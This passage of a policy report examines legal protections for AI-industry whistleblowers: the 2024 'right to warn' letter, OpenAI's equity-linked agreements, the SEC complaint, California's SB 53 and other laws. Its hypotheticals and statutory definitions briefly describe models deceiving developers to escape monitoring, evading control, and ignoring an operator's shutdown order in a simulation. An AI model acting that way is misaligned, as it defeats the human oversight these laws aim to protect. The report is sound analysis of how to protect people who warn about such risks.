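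### Preventing disasters

Most of the evidence on whistleblowing concerns fraud, which usually depends on concealment, so exposing it tends to stop it. A physical danger can continue even after officials know about it. NASA officials knew about the O-rings, and NRC staff knew about the fuel at Millstone. Studies of how often employees reveal fraud don't measure how often they would persuade managers to give up a risk the managers already know about and accept.

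The SEC can still fine a company and return money to investors after a fraud has run for years, but a warning about a reactor or a shuttle has to reach someone who can act on it before an accident happens. A retaliation ruling a year later comes too late to prevent the accident.

Major accidents are also too rare for researchers to study with the kinds of comparisons they use for fraud. Suppose a whistleblower law halved an industry's yearly chance of a major accident, from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200. Over 40 years, the industry would have a 67 percent chance of avoiding any major accident without the law and an 82 percent chance with it. Forty years without a major accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the law had worked, and a single one would not prove that it had failed.

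Counting confirmed safety concerns partly avoids this problem because there are many more of them. But a confirmed concern may be a missing signature or a cooling system that would have failed in an emergency, and the NRC counts both equally in its overall percentages. Its review of Millstone found that only a few of the workers' concerns had affected safety. To estimate how many accidents whistleblowers prevent, the NRC would also need to know which serious faults its inspectors or the company would have found in time anyway.

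## What did the 2024 "right to warn" letter ask for, and which precedents were invoked for it?

The campaign to protect AI whistleblowers grew out of a dispute over contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Vox's report that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. Employees who refused to sign risked losing vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned.

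Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at OpenAI, refused to sign. He had resigned in April because he no longer trusted the company to develop artificial general intelligence responsibly. In a statement reprinted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8*, he said it was clear that he would lose his equity in 60 days if he didn't sign. The equity made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth, and press estimates put it at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a non-profit that advises AI employees. He said he wanted to stay free to criticise OpenAI, though he did not yet know what he would say. The duty of confidentiality he had accepted when he joined still limited what he could disclose.

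OpenAI retreated within a week of the Vox report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the threat to do so. Vox then obtained documents that contained such provisions and were signed by Altman and other executives, Gizmodo reported. On 23 May the company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity whether or not they had signed the agreement, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Kokotajlo kept his shares. OpenAI also told CNBC, as cited by Quartz, that it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former employees from it unless the promise was mutual.

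Some former employees were still unsure what they could say. Jeremy Schlatter received a release from his non-disparagement agreement but worried that he could not mention that the agreement had existed, so he asked OpenAI for permission. Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR tests AI models, pointed out that her agreement could change only through a document signed by both sides, so it was unclear whether OpenAI's email had changed it.

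Employees who kept their equity also needed a way to sell it. OpenAI was private and controlled the occasional sales of staff shares. In at least two of these sales, former employees could sell up to $2 million of shares and current employees up to $10 million, according to CNBC documents that Mowshowitz cites. A critic could therefore keep her shares and still fear that the company would exclude her from the next sale.

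Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor who represented Kokotajlo and other former employees for free, told Gazetteer SF that California law treats vested options as wages, which an employer cannot withhold to make someone sign a contract. But Bullock and Arnold point out that OpenAI's promises did not change the law that had let it propose these contracts, and that another AI company could propose similar ones.

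### The letter and its argument

On 4 June 2024, Jacob Hilton, Kokotajlo, Ramana Kumar and ten others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the thirteen were current or former employees of OpenAI, and the other two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including all four who were still at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, all leading AI researchers, endorsed the letter. Neel Nanda, who signed under his own name while working at Google DeepMind, said he had no particular warning to give about his employer. He wanted to show that the demands applied to every frontier company.

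The signatories argued that AI companies knew a great deal about their models' dangers and had financial reasons to avoid oversight. The companies had only weak duties to share this information with governments, and none to share it with the public. Until governments could oversee the companies effectively, current and former employees were among the few people who could hold the companies to account. But confidentiality agreements allowed employees to raise their concerns only with the companies, and ordinary whistleblower protections focused on illegal activity, while many of the risks were not yet regulated.

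Hilton gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a published plan for testing whether new models posed serious risks. If commercial pressure left the testers too little time, they might know that OpenAI had broken its promise but have nobody outside the company to tell, because breaking a voluntary promise is not necessarily illegal.

Stephen Kohn, a whistleblower lawyer, thought existing law protected employees more than the signatories believed. Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024) reports his view that public-policy rules in about 45 states, including California, should cover someone with a valid concern about a catastrophe even if no one has broken a law. The court decisions that Wilson and colleagues describe are stricter, so an engineer could not rely on Kohn's argument when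 deciding whether to speak up.

### The four principles

The signatories asked companies to adopt four principles voluntarily. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, called them principles rather than laws and expected companies and lawmakers to work out the details.

The first principle would stop companies from forbidding criticism about risk by contract or punishing it by interfering with vested pay. It covers opinions and public facts, so a company could accept it without exposing confidential information. OpenAI had already promised much of this in May.

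Under the second principle, companies would provide a "verifiably anonymous" way to send concerns to their board, to regulators and to an independent organisation with relevant expertise. Saunders wanted all three to receive each report at the same time, so that no single recipient could suppress it. His example of a bad system is a hotline to one director who can tell who is calling. The independent organisation would have to keep the company's secrets, but it could warn the public in general terms that it had received several serious concerns and thought the company was acting irresponsibly.

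Under the third principle, companies would support open criticism and let employees raise concerns about risk in public, as long as the employees protected trade secrets and other intellectual property. Saunders defined trade secrets as information that could help a competitor copy a system. Companies often treat everything they have not published as confidential, which is a much broader category. If managers said in a meeting that they did not care whether their model made fair decisions, for example, an employee could repeat that without revealing how the model worked.

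The fourth principle forbids retaliation against employees who publicly share confidential information about risks after other processes have failed. Under it, employees should never reveal more than necessary, and they should use an adequate anonymous channel first once one exists. Until then, they should remain free to go to the public.

### The dispute over going public

The fourth principle caused the most argument. Joshua Achiam, who worked at OpenAI, agreed that whistleblower protection should exist but thought this version would give safety staff "carte blanche" to disclose confidential information on their own judgement. Some of that information could be dangerous in itself. He also expected product teams to stop inviting safety researchers to sensitive meetings if those researchers might later publish what they heard.

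Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues brought her into launch discussions knowing that her ethical concerns could delay or stop a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. This answers only part of Achiam's objection, because her example is about concerns raised inside the company. Colleagues who welcome those may still be wary of someone who might take confidential material to a newspaper.

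Achiam thought it would have been enough to protect discussions of risk that revealed nothing confidential. Hilton's example shows why that might not work. A tester could hardly show that the company had cut its safety tests short without describing the tests, which the company would almost certainly treat as confidential.

Employees would have to try an adequate channel first, so "carte blanche" overstates what the signatories asked for. But the letter does not define when a channel is adequate or when it has failed. Saunders suggested that a company might have 30 days to say how it would address a concern, after which an employee who had heard nothing could speak to a reporter. That would cover a company that ignores the employee, but not one that investigates, replies in time and concludes that she is wrong. George Galatis and his managers at Millstone had this kind of disagreement about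 the danger of overloading a cooling pool.

Trade secrets are another difficulty because the third principle explicitly protects them but the fourth does not, and Saunders applied the fourth to all confidential information related to a concern. Suppose the California engineer whose model planned an attack on a power grid hears nothing for a month and goes to a newspaper. Publishing the prompts that got past the safeguards may help an attacker, but without them readers cannot check her claim and the company can deny it. A competent regulator could take the full evidence in confidence and repeat the test.

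Mistaken reports also do less harm when they are confidential. The NRC confirms only about one in five of the concerns it receives about reactors, and an unfounded one mainly takes up its staff's time. A false alarm in the press could frighten the public and damage a company before anyone had checked it. Unlike most American whistleblower laws, the fourth principle does not even require the employee's belief to be reasonable.

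Mowshowitz supported the first three principles but thought the fourth went too far. He suggested that employees should break the rules in an extreme case and accept the consequences, but that companies should at least agree not to sue or blacklist them. That would work for someone as determined as Kokotajlo, but a more cautious colleague would stay silent.

The best argument for the fourth principle is that it gives companies a reason to build a channel that employees trust. Under it, employees can go public only when no adequate channel exists, so a company that wants to keep its secrets has to provide one. The principle is a poor substitute for a regulator, and the signatories presented employees' role as necessary only while effective government oversight was missing. In September 2024 Saunders (2024) told a Senate committee that Congress should create an independent oversight organisation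 and require companies to be more transparent.

### How the companies replied

OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record, that rigorous debate was crucial and that it would keep engaging with governments and others. It also pointed to an anonymous hotline for employees. The statement did not commit the company to the four principles. Google declined to comment.

Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that the group had made few specific allegations. In an accompanying New York Times article, Kokotajlo made only one, which was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. Platformer accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain the lack of detail. Outsiders could not tell whether they did, because employees with little to reveal would also write a vague letter.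 Kokotajlo also said on a podcast that people did not need OpenAI's secrets to understand the dangers of advanced AI, which somewhat weakened the case for disclosing them.

Companies later moved towards some of the principles. In July 2024 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said that the company had been removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements since June and would not enforce the old ones. In October OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and confirms employees' right to report to government agencies, although AIWI warns that the promise may not be legally binding.

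In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, scored companies on whether they had said that their secrecy agreements do not restrict safety whistleblowing. Anthropic received 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google 7 each, and Meta and xAI zero. The scores measure what companies have disclosed, not how they would treat an employee who blew the whistle.

### The complaint to the SEC

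Kohn's law firm filed a complaint with the SEC about OpenAI's agreements on behalf of one or more whistleblowers, then wrote to the agency's chair, Gary Gensler, on 1 July 2024. The Washington Post obtained the letter to Gensler from a congressional source and published the story on 13 July. The whistleblowers stayed anonymous, so it is unclear whether any of them signed the open letter.

Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024) lists four alleged violations:

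- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reports to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities.
- The agreements themselves were confidential, even though they contained violations.
- Employees had to give up the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

These allegations avoided the problem the open letter had identified, because the whistleblowers did not have to show that any AI risk was illegal. Under Rule 21F-17, the wording of a contract can itself be a violation. But the rule covers only reports to the SEC, so even a complete victory would have done little for the letter's wider demands.

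The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a nondisclosure clause, fine the company for the improper ones, and make it tell current and former employees about their rights. They argued that OpenAI's reforms should not end the matter, since the SEC had penalised KBR even though it had agreed to correct its wording.

Business Insider's *Read the letter OpenAI whistleblowers sent to the SEC* (2024) reported that the SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, and nobody has publicly disclosed any resulting action. The complaint got attention in Congress. Five senators wrote to Altman in July, and on 1 August Grassley (2024) asked him how many employees had requested permission since 2023 to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it.

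### Who cited which precedent

In their letter, the signatories referred only to a history of retaliation "across the industry" and acknowledged that others had spoken up before them. They did not cite Challenger, Enron, the nuclear cases or any whistleblower statute. Hilton pointed to organisations that help technology whistleblowers. Platformer compared the signatories with Frances Haugen, who leaked internal documents from Facebook, and Timnit Gebru, an AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google. Lessig had represented Haugen too.

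Saunders compared AI with other dangerous technologies, but he was not discussing whistleblower law. Tangermann reported that Saunders used to ask himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo programme or the Titanic. Saunders also imagined himself as a nuclear physicist in *Principles for the AGI Race*.

The SEC complaint brought financial law into the debate. Kohn's firm relied on Dodd-Frank and the SEC's earlier cases, and its letter quoted a Senate report on Sarbanes-Oxley that condemned a "corporate code of silence". Dodd-Frank already applied to OpenAI, so it was more than an analogy.

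Journalists and campaigners added the nuclear precedent. Lovely's *Laws Need to Catch Up to Artificial Intelligence’s Unique Risks* (2024) argued that AI workers needed rights like those of people who report violations of the Atomic Energy Act. National Law Review's *An AI Whistleblower Bill is Urgently Needed* (2025) cited the 1978 nuclear law, the 2000 aviation law, the 1989 Act for federal employees and Dodd-Frank as examples of Congress protecting workers in particular fields.

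These examples support a law for a single industry, but most of them do not solve the problem the signatories described. An AI law copied from the nuclear one, for example, would protect few warnings until there were detailed safety rules that AI companies could violate.

Bullock and Arnold cited two closer precedents, neither of which requires the worker to identify a broken rule. One is the protection for federal employees who report a substantial and specific danger, and the other is a law covering railway workers who report hazardous safety or security conditions.

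In June 2025, 22 advocacy groups wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy in support of a federal AI whistleblower bill. They cited the open letter and described earlier disclosures in Silicon Valley, but not Challenger, Enron or a nuclear case.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), which mentions Enron by name, argues that Congress passed Sarbanes-Oxley and Dodd-Frank only after financial disasters and should not wait for one in AI. It says that no one had spoken up before those disasters. This is wrong about Enron, where Sherron Watkins had warned Kenneth Lay. Her case suggests that AI employees will need both permission to give warnings and someone able to act on them.

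None of these advocates cited Challenger in support of the letter. The comparison between AI testers and Roger Boisjoly is an observer's, but it is useful because he too warned of a danger without alleging a crime.

The table below makes a similar comparison for each principle. The signatories did not cite any of these rules themselves.

| Principle | Nearest American precedent | What the principle would add |
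|---|---|---|
| No contracts or equity threats to stop criticism | NRC and SEC rules against agreements that discourage reporting | Protection for criticism in public |
| Anonymous reports to the board, regulators and an independent organisation | Sarbanes-Oxley's anonymous complaints to audit committees; the outside overseer at Millstone | A channel for AI risks that reaches all three |
| A culture of open criticism | The NRC's 1996 policy on a safety-conscious work environment | Freedom to raise concerns in public |
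| No retaliation for revealing confidential information after other processes fail | No close match for private-sector workers; federal employees can go to the press if secrecy rules allow it | Protection even when the information is confidential |

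## What do SB 53 and the other AI laws protect, and where do they stop?

About sixteen months after the "right to warn" letter, California gave some AI employees a right to report certain dangers even when their company has broken no law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) on 29 September 2025. The Act added this right to the state's Labor Code as sections 1107 to 1107.2, which took effect in January 2026. It also places new duties on frontier developers, so their employees have more violations to report.

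A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting its affiliates.

### Reporting a violation

Most of the new duties fall on large developers. Each must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. When it releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and explain how much it involved outside evaluators.

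Every frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer also may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

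A company that neglects these duties breaks California law, so section 1102.5, the state's general whistleblower statute, protects any employee who reports it. In Jacob Hilton's example, a tester would have had no violation to report if OpenAI had broken its promises about safety testing. SB 53 would help that tester, because a large developer violates it by not following its own framework.

How much this helps depends on what the company has promised. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) notes that the bill sets no specific standards and only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. If a company's framework is vague, its employees have little to report. A company can also weaken its framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. George Galatis could hold Millstone's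 owner to limits that the owner could not change as easily.

### Reporting a danger

Only covered employees are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines them as employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) if the theft causes death, injury or property damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

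Nobody knows yet how many people this definition covers. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* suggests that it could include everyone in information security, since they help prevent theft of the weights, or only the safety team, or only part of that team. An engineer who is unsure has to guess before she reports. If she wrongly concludes that her job qualifies, the law doesn't protect her, though it would if she were reasonably mistaken only about the danger.

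She must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. The law for federal employees uses almost the same phrase but has no minimum number of casualties. SB 53 requires a foreseeable and material risk that the company's model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

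- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already find elsewhere in much the same form, and risks from lawful activity of the federal government. It also excludes harm from the model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share price does not count towards the $1 billion.

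These sections cover more models than the rest of SB 53. The Act applies only to developers that have trained a model above the computing threshold, but a covered employee of such a developer may report a danger from any of its general-purpose models, including smaller ones.

SB 53 protects covered employees who report a danger, even if it has not hurt anyone yet. San Francisco Public Press, which investigated how the law changed before it passed, reported that employees are mostly protected only after someone has been hurt. It seems to have misread the law's list of critical safety incidents. Three of the four kinds do require harm, but the list determines which employees are covered, not what they may report.

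The table compares the two kinds of report.

| | Violation of law (section 1102.5) | Catastrophic risk (section 1107.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Any employee | Covered employees only |
| Subject | A breach of any law, including SB 53 | A danger that meets the definition, even if lawful |
| Recipients outside the company | Any government or law enforcement agency | The Attorney General or a federal authority |
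| Recipients inside | Someone with authority over her, or an employee with authority to investigate | Someone with authority over her, or a covered employee with authority to investigate |

Section 1107.1 also protects covered employees who report a breach of SB 53 itself.

### Recipients and contracts

SB 53 protects reports to managers, which avoids the gap that the Fifth Circuit found in the nuclear law in 1984. It is less clear about which outside recipients qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, asks whether "Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. This probably makes no practical difference, because the federal Attorney General would count as a "federal authority" anyway. Her doubt about whether a member of Congress is a federal authority matters more, because SB 53, unlike Sarbanes-Oxley, does not list Congress.

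The Office of Emergency Services receives the companies' incident reports, but SB 53 does not list it among the recipients for employees' warnings about catastrophic risk. An employee may report to the office under section 1102.5 only if she believes that someone has broken the law.

Section 1107.1 also forbids any rule, policy or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a protected report. The ban resembles the NRC's rule on employment agreements and the SEC's Rule 21F-17, but it extends to AI dangers that neither agency regulates. A company can still ask staff to promise not to criticise it in public, because the ban covers only reports to the listed recipients. Contracts that put an employee's shares at risk are a harder case, since the section does not mention equity. But cancelling shares to punish a protected report would probably count as retaliation, because the section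 does not limit retaliation to pay or dismissal.

Companies must tell covered employees about these rights, either with a notice in the workplace or in writing at least once a year.

### The anonymous channel

A large developer must also provide a "reasonable" internal process for anonymous reports. It must update the employee every month on the investigation and on what the company has done. At least once a quarter, it must share reports and responses with its officers and directors, except those whom the report accuses of wrongdoing.

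The closest precedent for SB 53's internal reporting channel is the anonymous channel for accounting complaints under Sarbanes-Oxley. SB 53 adds updates to the worker who made the report. The NRC also writes to workers with the outcome of their allegations, but it is a regulator describing its own inquiry, while under SB 53 the company reports on itself.

The channel may not keep employees anonymous in practice. If only a dozen people tested a model, its managers can probably work out who complained, and the Institute for Law & AI notes that nothing explicitly stops them from trying. An employee may use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger, but she can sue over retaliation only if she had reasonable cause to believe it. Someone with a sincere but poorly supported worry could therefore use the channel properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under section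 1107.1.

Covered employees who report outside the company have some confidentiality, so the Institute for Law & AI is only partly right to criticise the lack of a guarantee. They may call the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, and according to the Assembly committee's analysis, officials must keep the caller's identity confidential during their initial review. SB 53 also exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests. The Attorney General may pass these reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and security.

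### Going to court

A covered employee who sues benefits from the contributing-factor test, which California already used for its general whistleblower statute. She can also ask the court for temporary relief before trial. The judge must grant appropriate relief if there is reasonable cause to believe the company has violated the section, and must consider whether colleagues would otherwise be afraid to use their rights. The order stays in force during an appeal. Quick relief matters most for an engineer whose visa depends on her job. The company may still discipline an employee for unrelated conduct.

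A court may make the company pay a whistleblower's legal fees if she wins. Section 1107.1 has no specific provision on back pay or damages, and Luskin expects companies to fight over this. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), written for employers, advises that covered employees may seek damages for any harm they suffer. That reading seems more likely, since the section's remedies are in addition to those in other state laws. But Luskin points out that SB 53 allows companies to require arbitration, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley lets workers take their claims to a jury.

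The state's penalty for retaliation is small. SB 53's fines of up to $1 million cover missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and departures from a company's framework, but not retaliation against whistleblowers. The Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty under existing law at $10,000 per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much in under eleven minutes. A lawsuit is a greater deterrent, since two years' lost pay at the median that Ganz and Koch cite for Anthropic engineers would come to about $1.1 million.

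### Four employees

The California engineer who got a model to plan an attack on a power grid would be better protected than before, but she could still lose. Her job is testing models for danger, so she is very likely a covered employee, and she sent her results to a federal agency. A regional blackout could easily cause more than $1 billion in damage. But a person would have to act on the model's plan, and the Institute for Law & AI reads the definition of catastrophic risk as excluding any cyberattack that a human directs, however large. She would have a stronger claim if the company had promised in its framework to hold back such a model until its safeguards withstood testing, because the release would then be a violation.

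A safety evaluator faces a different obstacle, which is the number of people harmed. She tests a model that controls valves at a chemical plant. In a simulation, the model ignores an operator's order to shut down, and she thinks the same behaviour in the real plant could release a gas that kills 30 workers. This kind of danger qualifies because the model would be evading its user's control, but 30 deaths are too few. The law counts deaths and serious injuries together, so her report would qualify if she also reasonably expected at least 21 other people to be seriously injured.

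The threshold can exclude a danger with a higher expected death toll than one it covers. A 5 percent chance of killing 60 people, or three expected deaths, might qualify if a court considered the risk material. A 50 percent chance of killing 30 people and injuring nobody would not qualify, even though the expected death toll is 15. To report the second danger safely, the evaluator would need to find a violation, such as the company skipping a safety test its framework required.

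A biologist works for an outside firm that a developer has hired to test its model. The model gives her expert help with making a virus that could kill thousands of people, and she reports this to the Attorney General. This is the sort of danger the law describes, but she is not the developer's employee, so she has no claim under section 1107.1 if the developer ends the firm's contract because of her report. If her own firm fires her to please the developer, section 1102.5 would help only if she had reported a violation.

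She might persuade a court that the developer was effectively her employer too. Greenberg Traurig warns companies that California defines employment broadly and can hold joint employers liable, and the Institute for Law & AI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might count as an employee. These arguments could win a lawsuit, but they give her little assurance when she is deciding whether to report.

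Finally, a marketing employee sees her company announce that outside experts found no serious weapons risk in its new model, but she has read an email in which those experts described one. She is almost certainly not a covered employee. However, SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so section 1102.5 protects her if she reports this one to the Attorney General or to her manager. She therefore has much better protection than the biologist, though she may know less about the model. Her protection is stronger after the announcement, because until then the company has made no false statement.

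### How the clause narrowed

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, had first proposed protecting AI whistleblowers in a broader safety bill, SB 1047. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, initially contained little except whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster, and its other safety duties were added later.

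The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (April 2025) quoted the bill's sponsors, who wanted to protect warnings about lawful conduct for the same reason the signatories of the 2024 letter did.

| | SB 1047, vetoed 2024 | SB 53 in March 2025 | SB 53 as passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could report a lawful danger | Employees and officers, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on the risk | The same groups | Employees responsible for the risk |
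| Casualties | "Mass casualties" | More than 100 deaths or serious injuries | More than 50, in a single incident |
| Damage | At least $500 million | More than $1 billion | More than $1 billion, in a single incident |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on critical infrastructure, including any that followed a model's precise instructions | Any cyberattack | Only attacks without meaningful human oversight |

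The grid engineer would probably have qualified under either earlier version. SB 1047 explicitly covered models that gave people precise instructions for attacking infrastructure, and the March 2025 draft had no requirement about who directed a cyberattack.

SB 1047 protected every employee, along with contractors and advisers involved in "assessing, managing, or addressing the risk". The final SB 53 uses nearly the same phrase to limit which employees may report a danger that breaks no law.

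Late amendments removed contractors from the bill's whistleblower protections. A legislative analysis of the 2 September 2025 version still mentioned "employees and contractors", but the analysis of the 5 September version mentioned only employees. The Assembly committee listed this removal among the changes Wiener had made to address opponents' concerns. When Public Press asked about the late amendments, Wiener said he could not recall the details, and his office would not say who had been involved.

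Some changes made the law stronger. The casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50. Covered employees also gained the right to report any breach of SB 53's new duties, whereas the March draft had protected only reports of critical risks and of false statements about them.

### Is the narrow protection justified?

AI companies had worried about trade secrets and bad publicity. Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise to Public Press, saying that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the law against the companies. The Institute for Law & AI criticizes the limit but says it should make reports better informed, because the people responsible for handling critical incidents are often the best placed to judge a risk.

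This is a reasonable argument for excluding someone who has only heard a rumour. It does not justify excluding outside testers, whom developers hire because they understand the danger, or an engineer who trains a model but whose job does not include safety. The trade-secret argument is also weaker than it looks, because the law protects reports only to government officials and people inside the company, and the biologist's report would have gone to the same official as a covered employee's.

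A harm threshold is easier to justify when the law imposes an expensive duty on companies. Detailed plans for every possible accident would cost them a lot, so SB 53 requires such plans only for catastrophes. Letting an employee confidentially report a danger that could kill 30 people costs much less. The Institute for Law & AI calls the 50-casualty minimum unprecedented in whistleblower law and expects it to discourage reports from people who cannot predict exactly how much harm a new technology will do.

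An employee needs only a reasonable belief about how much damage a risk would cause, not proof. Some critics exaggerate this burden, such as Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a campaign group, who told Public Press that an employee would need a "crystal ball" to prove the damage. But the employee does have to form a view about the number of victims, which a federal employee or a railway worker reporting a hazard does not.

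The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations thought the clause went too far. They argued that existing law already covered AI safety, and that "specific and substantial danger" was too subjective for research in which experts disagree about what is risky. They cited Sarbanes-Oxley as a law that protects reports of danger to the public, but it protects reports of fraud. Their second argument is stronger, although federal employees have relied on a very similar phrase for decades.

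Wiener told Public Press that SB 53 was the first law he knew of to protect reports of unsafe practices that might be legal. Public Press found older laws that do so in aviation, car manufacturing and railways, and these also protect contractors. It found another in California's health care law, which protects workers and patients who report unsafe care.

The exclusion of lawful federal activity could matter more as governments use more AI. Luskin cites the atomic bomb tests in Nevada, which were lawful but seriously harmed people's health. An employee who feared a similar disaster from a military use of her company's model could not rely on the catastrophic-risk clause.

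SB 53 also does not protect anyone who goes to the press, even if people are in imminent danger. Confidential reporting avoids the problems that the signatories of the 2024 letter and their critics disagreed about, but it works only if the recipient can act. The Institute for Law & AI points out that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law, and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The company could therefore still release a model after an employee reported it, even if she followed every rule and kept her job.

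### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, originally had its own whistleblower section for employees and contractors. According to Public Press, the version that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 relies on the state's existing labour law instead. The change removed little protection, because the labour law already covers employees and many independent contractors who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". It has no 50-person threshold, so it could protect both the evaluator and the biologist if they worked in New York. A worker must normally try to tell her employer before she goes to a public body.

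Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, takes effect in January 2027. Employees there can also use the Illinois Whistleblower Act, a general statute that since 2025 has protected workers who believe in good faith that they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to employees or the public. Both states therefore give most AI workers broader protection than California does against retaliation for warning of a danger that breaks no law, although more of the companies are in California.

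Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. It covers contractors, shareholders, volunteers and former staff, as well as relatives and colleagues who might suffer reprisals. The Institute for Law & AI thinks protecting relatives would also be useful in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

The directive also protects some public disclosures. A worker may go to the press if she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, or if she has already reported to the authorities and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. This is close to the letter's fourth principle, but it has a reasonable-belief standard and a clearer test for when other channels have failed.

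Like section 1102.5, the directive protects reports of lawbreaking, not of danger as such. This limit matters less in Europe because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. A company that ignored the biologist's virus could well be breaching that duty, which would give her a violation to report.

### Early cases

SB 53's protections are less than a year old, and no official count exists of how many people have used them. The Attorney General must produce anonymised yearly summaries of covered employees' reports, starting in 2027. The law does not require these summaries to include how many of those employees suffered retaliation.

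According to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*, a former xAI engineer has sued in a California court, claiming that the company fired him for repeatedly raising concerns about its chatbot, Grok, including concerns about safety and discriminatory bias. Bias is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so a warning about it would need to allege a violation of some other law. To use the catastrophic-risk clause for his safety concerns, he would have to show that managing such risks was part of his job and that he reasonably feared harm on the scale the law requires.

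## What would the proposed federal laws change?

An AI employee's right to warn of a danger that breaks no law depends on the state she works in, because Congress has not passed a law that covers her. The most detailed proposal is the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Charles Grassley introduced in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats. California Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Ted Lieu, a Democrat, sponsored a companion bill in the House. Grassley reused parts of two laws he had helped write, the 1989 law protecting federal employees who blow the whistle and the whistleblower section of Sarbanes-Oxley.

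### Dangers, violations and security lapses

The bill would protect reports of an "AI violation" or an "AI security vulnerability".

An AI violation can be a breach of any federal law "related to or committed during" the development, deployment or use of AI, or a "failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security. The second part covers lawful conduct and has no minimum number of casualties. The evaluator who thinks a model could release a gas that kills 30 workers would not have to expect more than 50 victims, as she does under SB 53. The engineer whose model planned an attack on a power grid would not lose her claim just because a person has to carry out the plan. The definition also covers models of any size and employers that are not frontier developers.

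An AI security vulnerability is a lapse that could let someone steal or otherwise acquire a system at or beyond the state of the art. The definition excludes older models, though some may still be dangerous if misused. An engineer could report that her company guards its newest model carelessly, even if nobody has tried to take it. Under SB 53, she would have to connect the lapse to a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law.

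In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want Congress to delete the phrase "failure to appropriately respond", which has no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that the phrase would require a whistleblower to establish both a danger and an inadequate response, and that a company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic.

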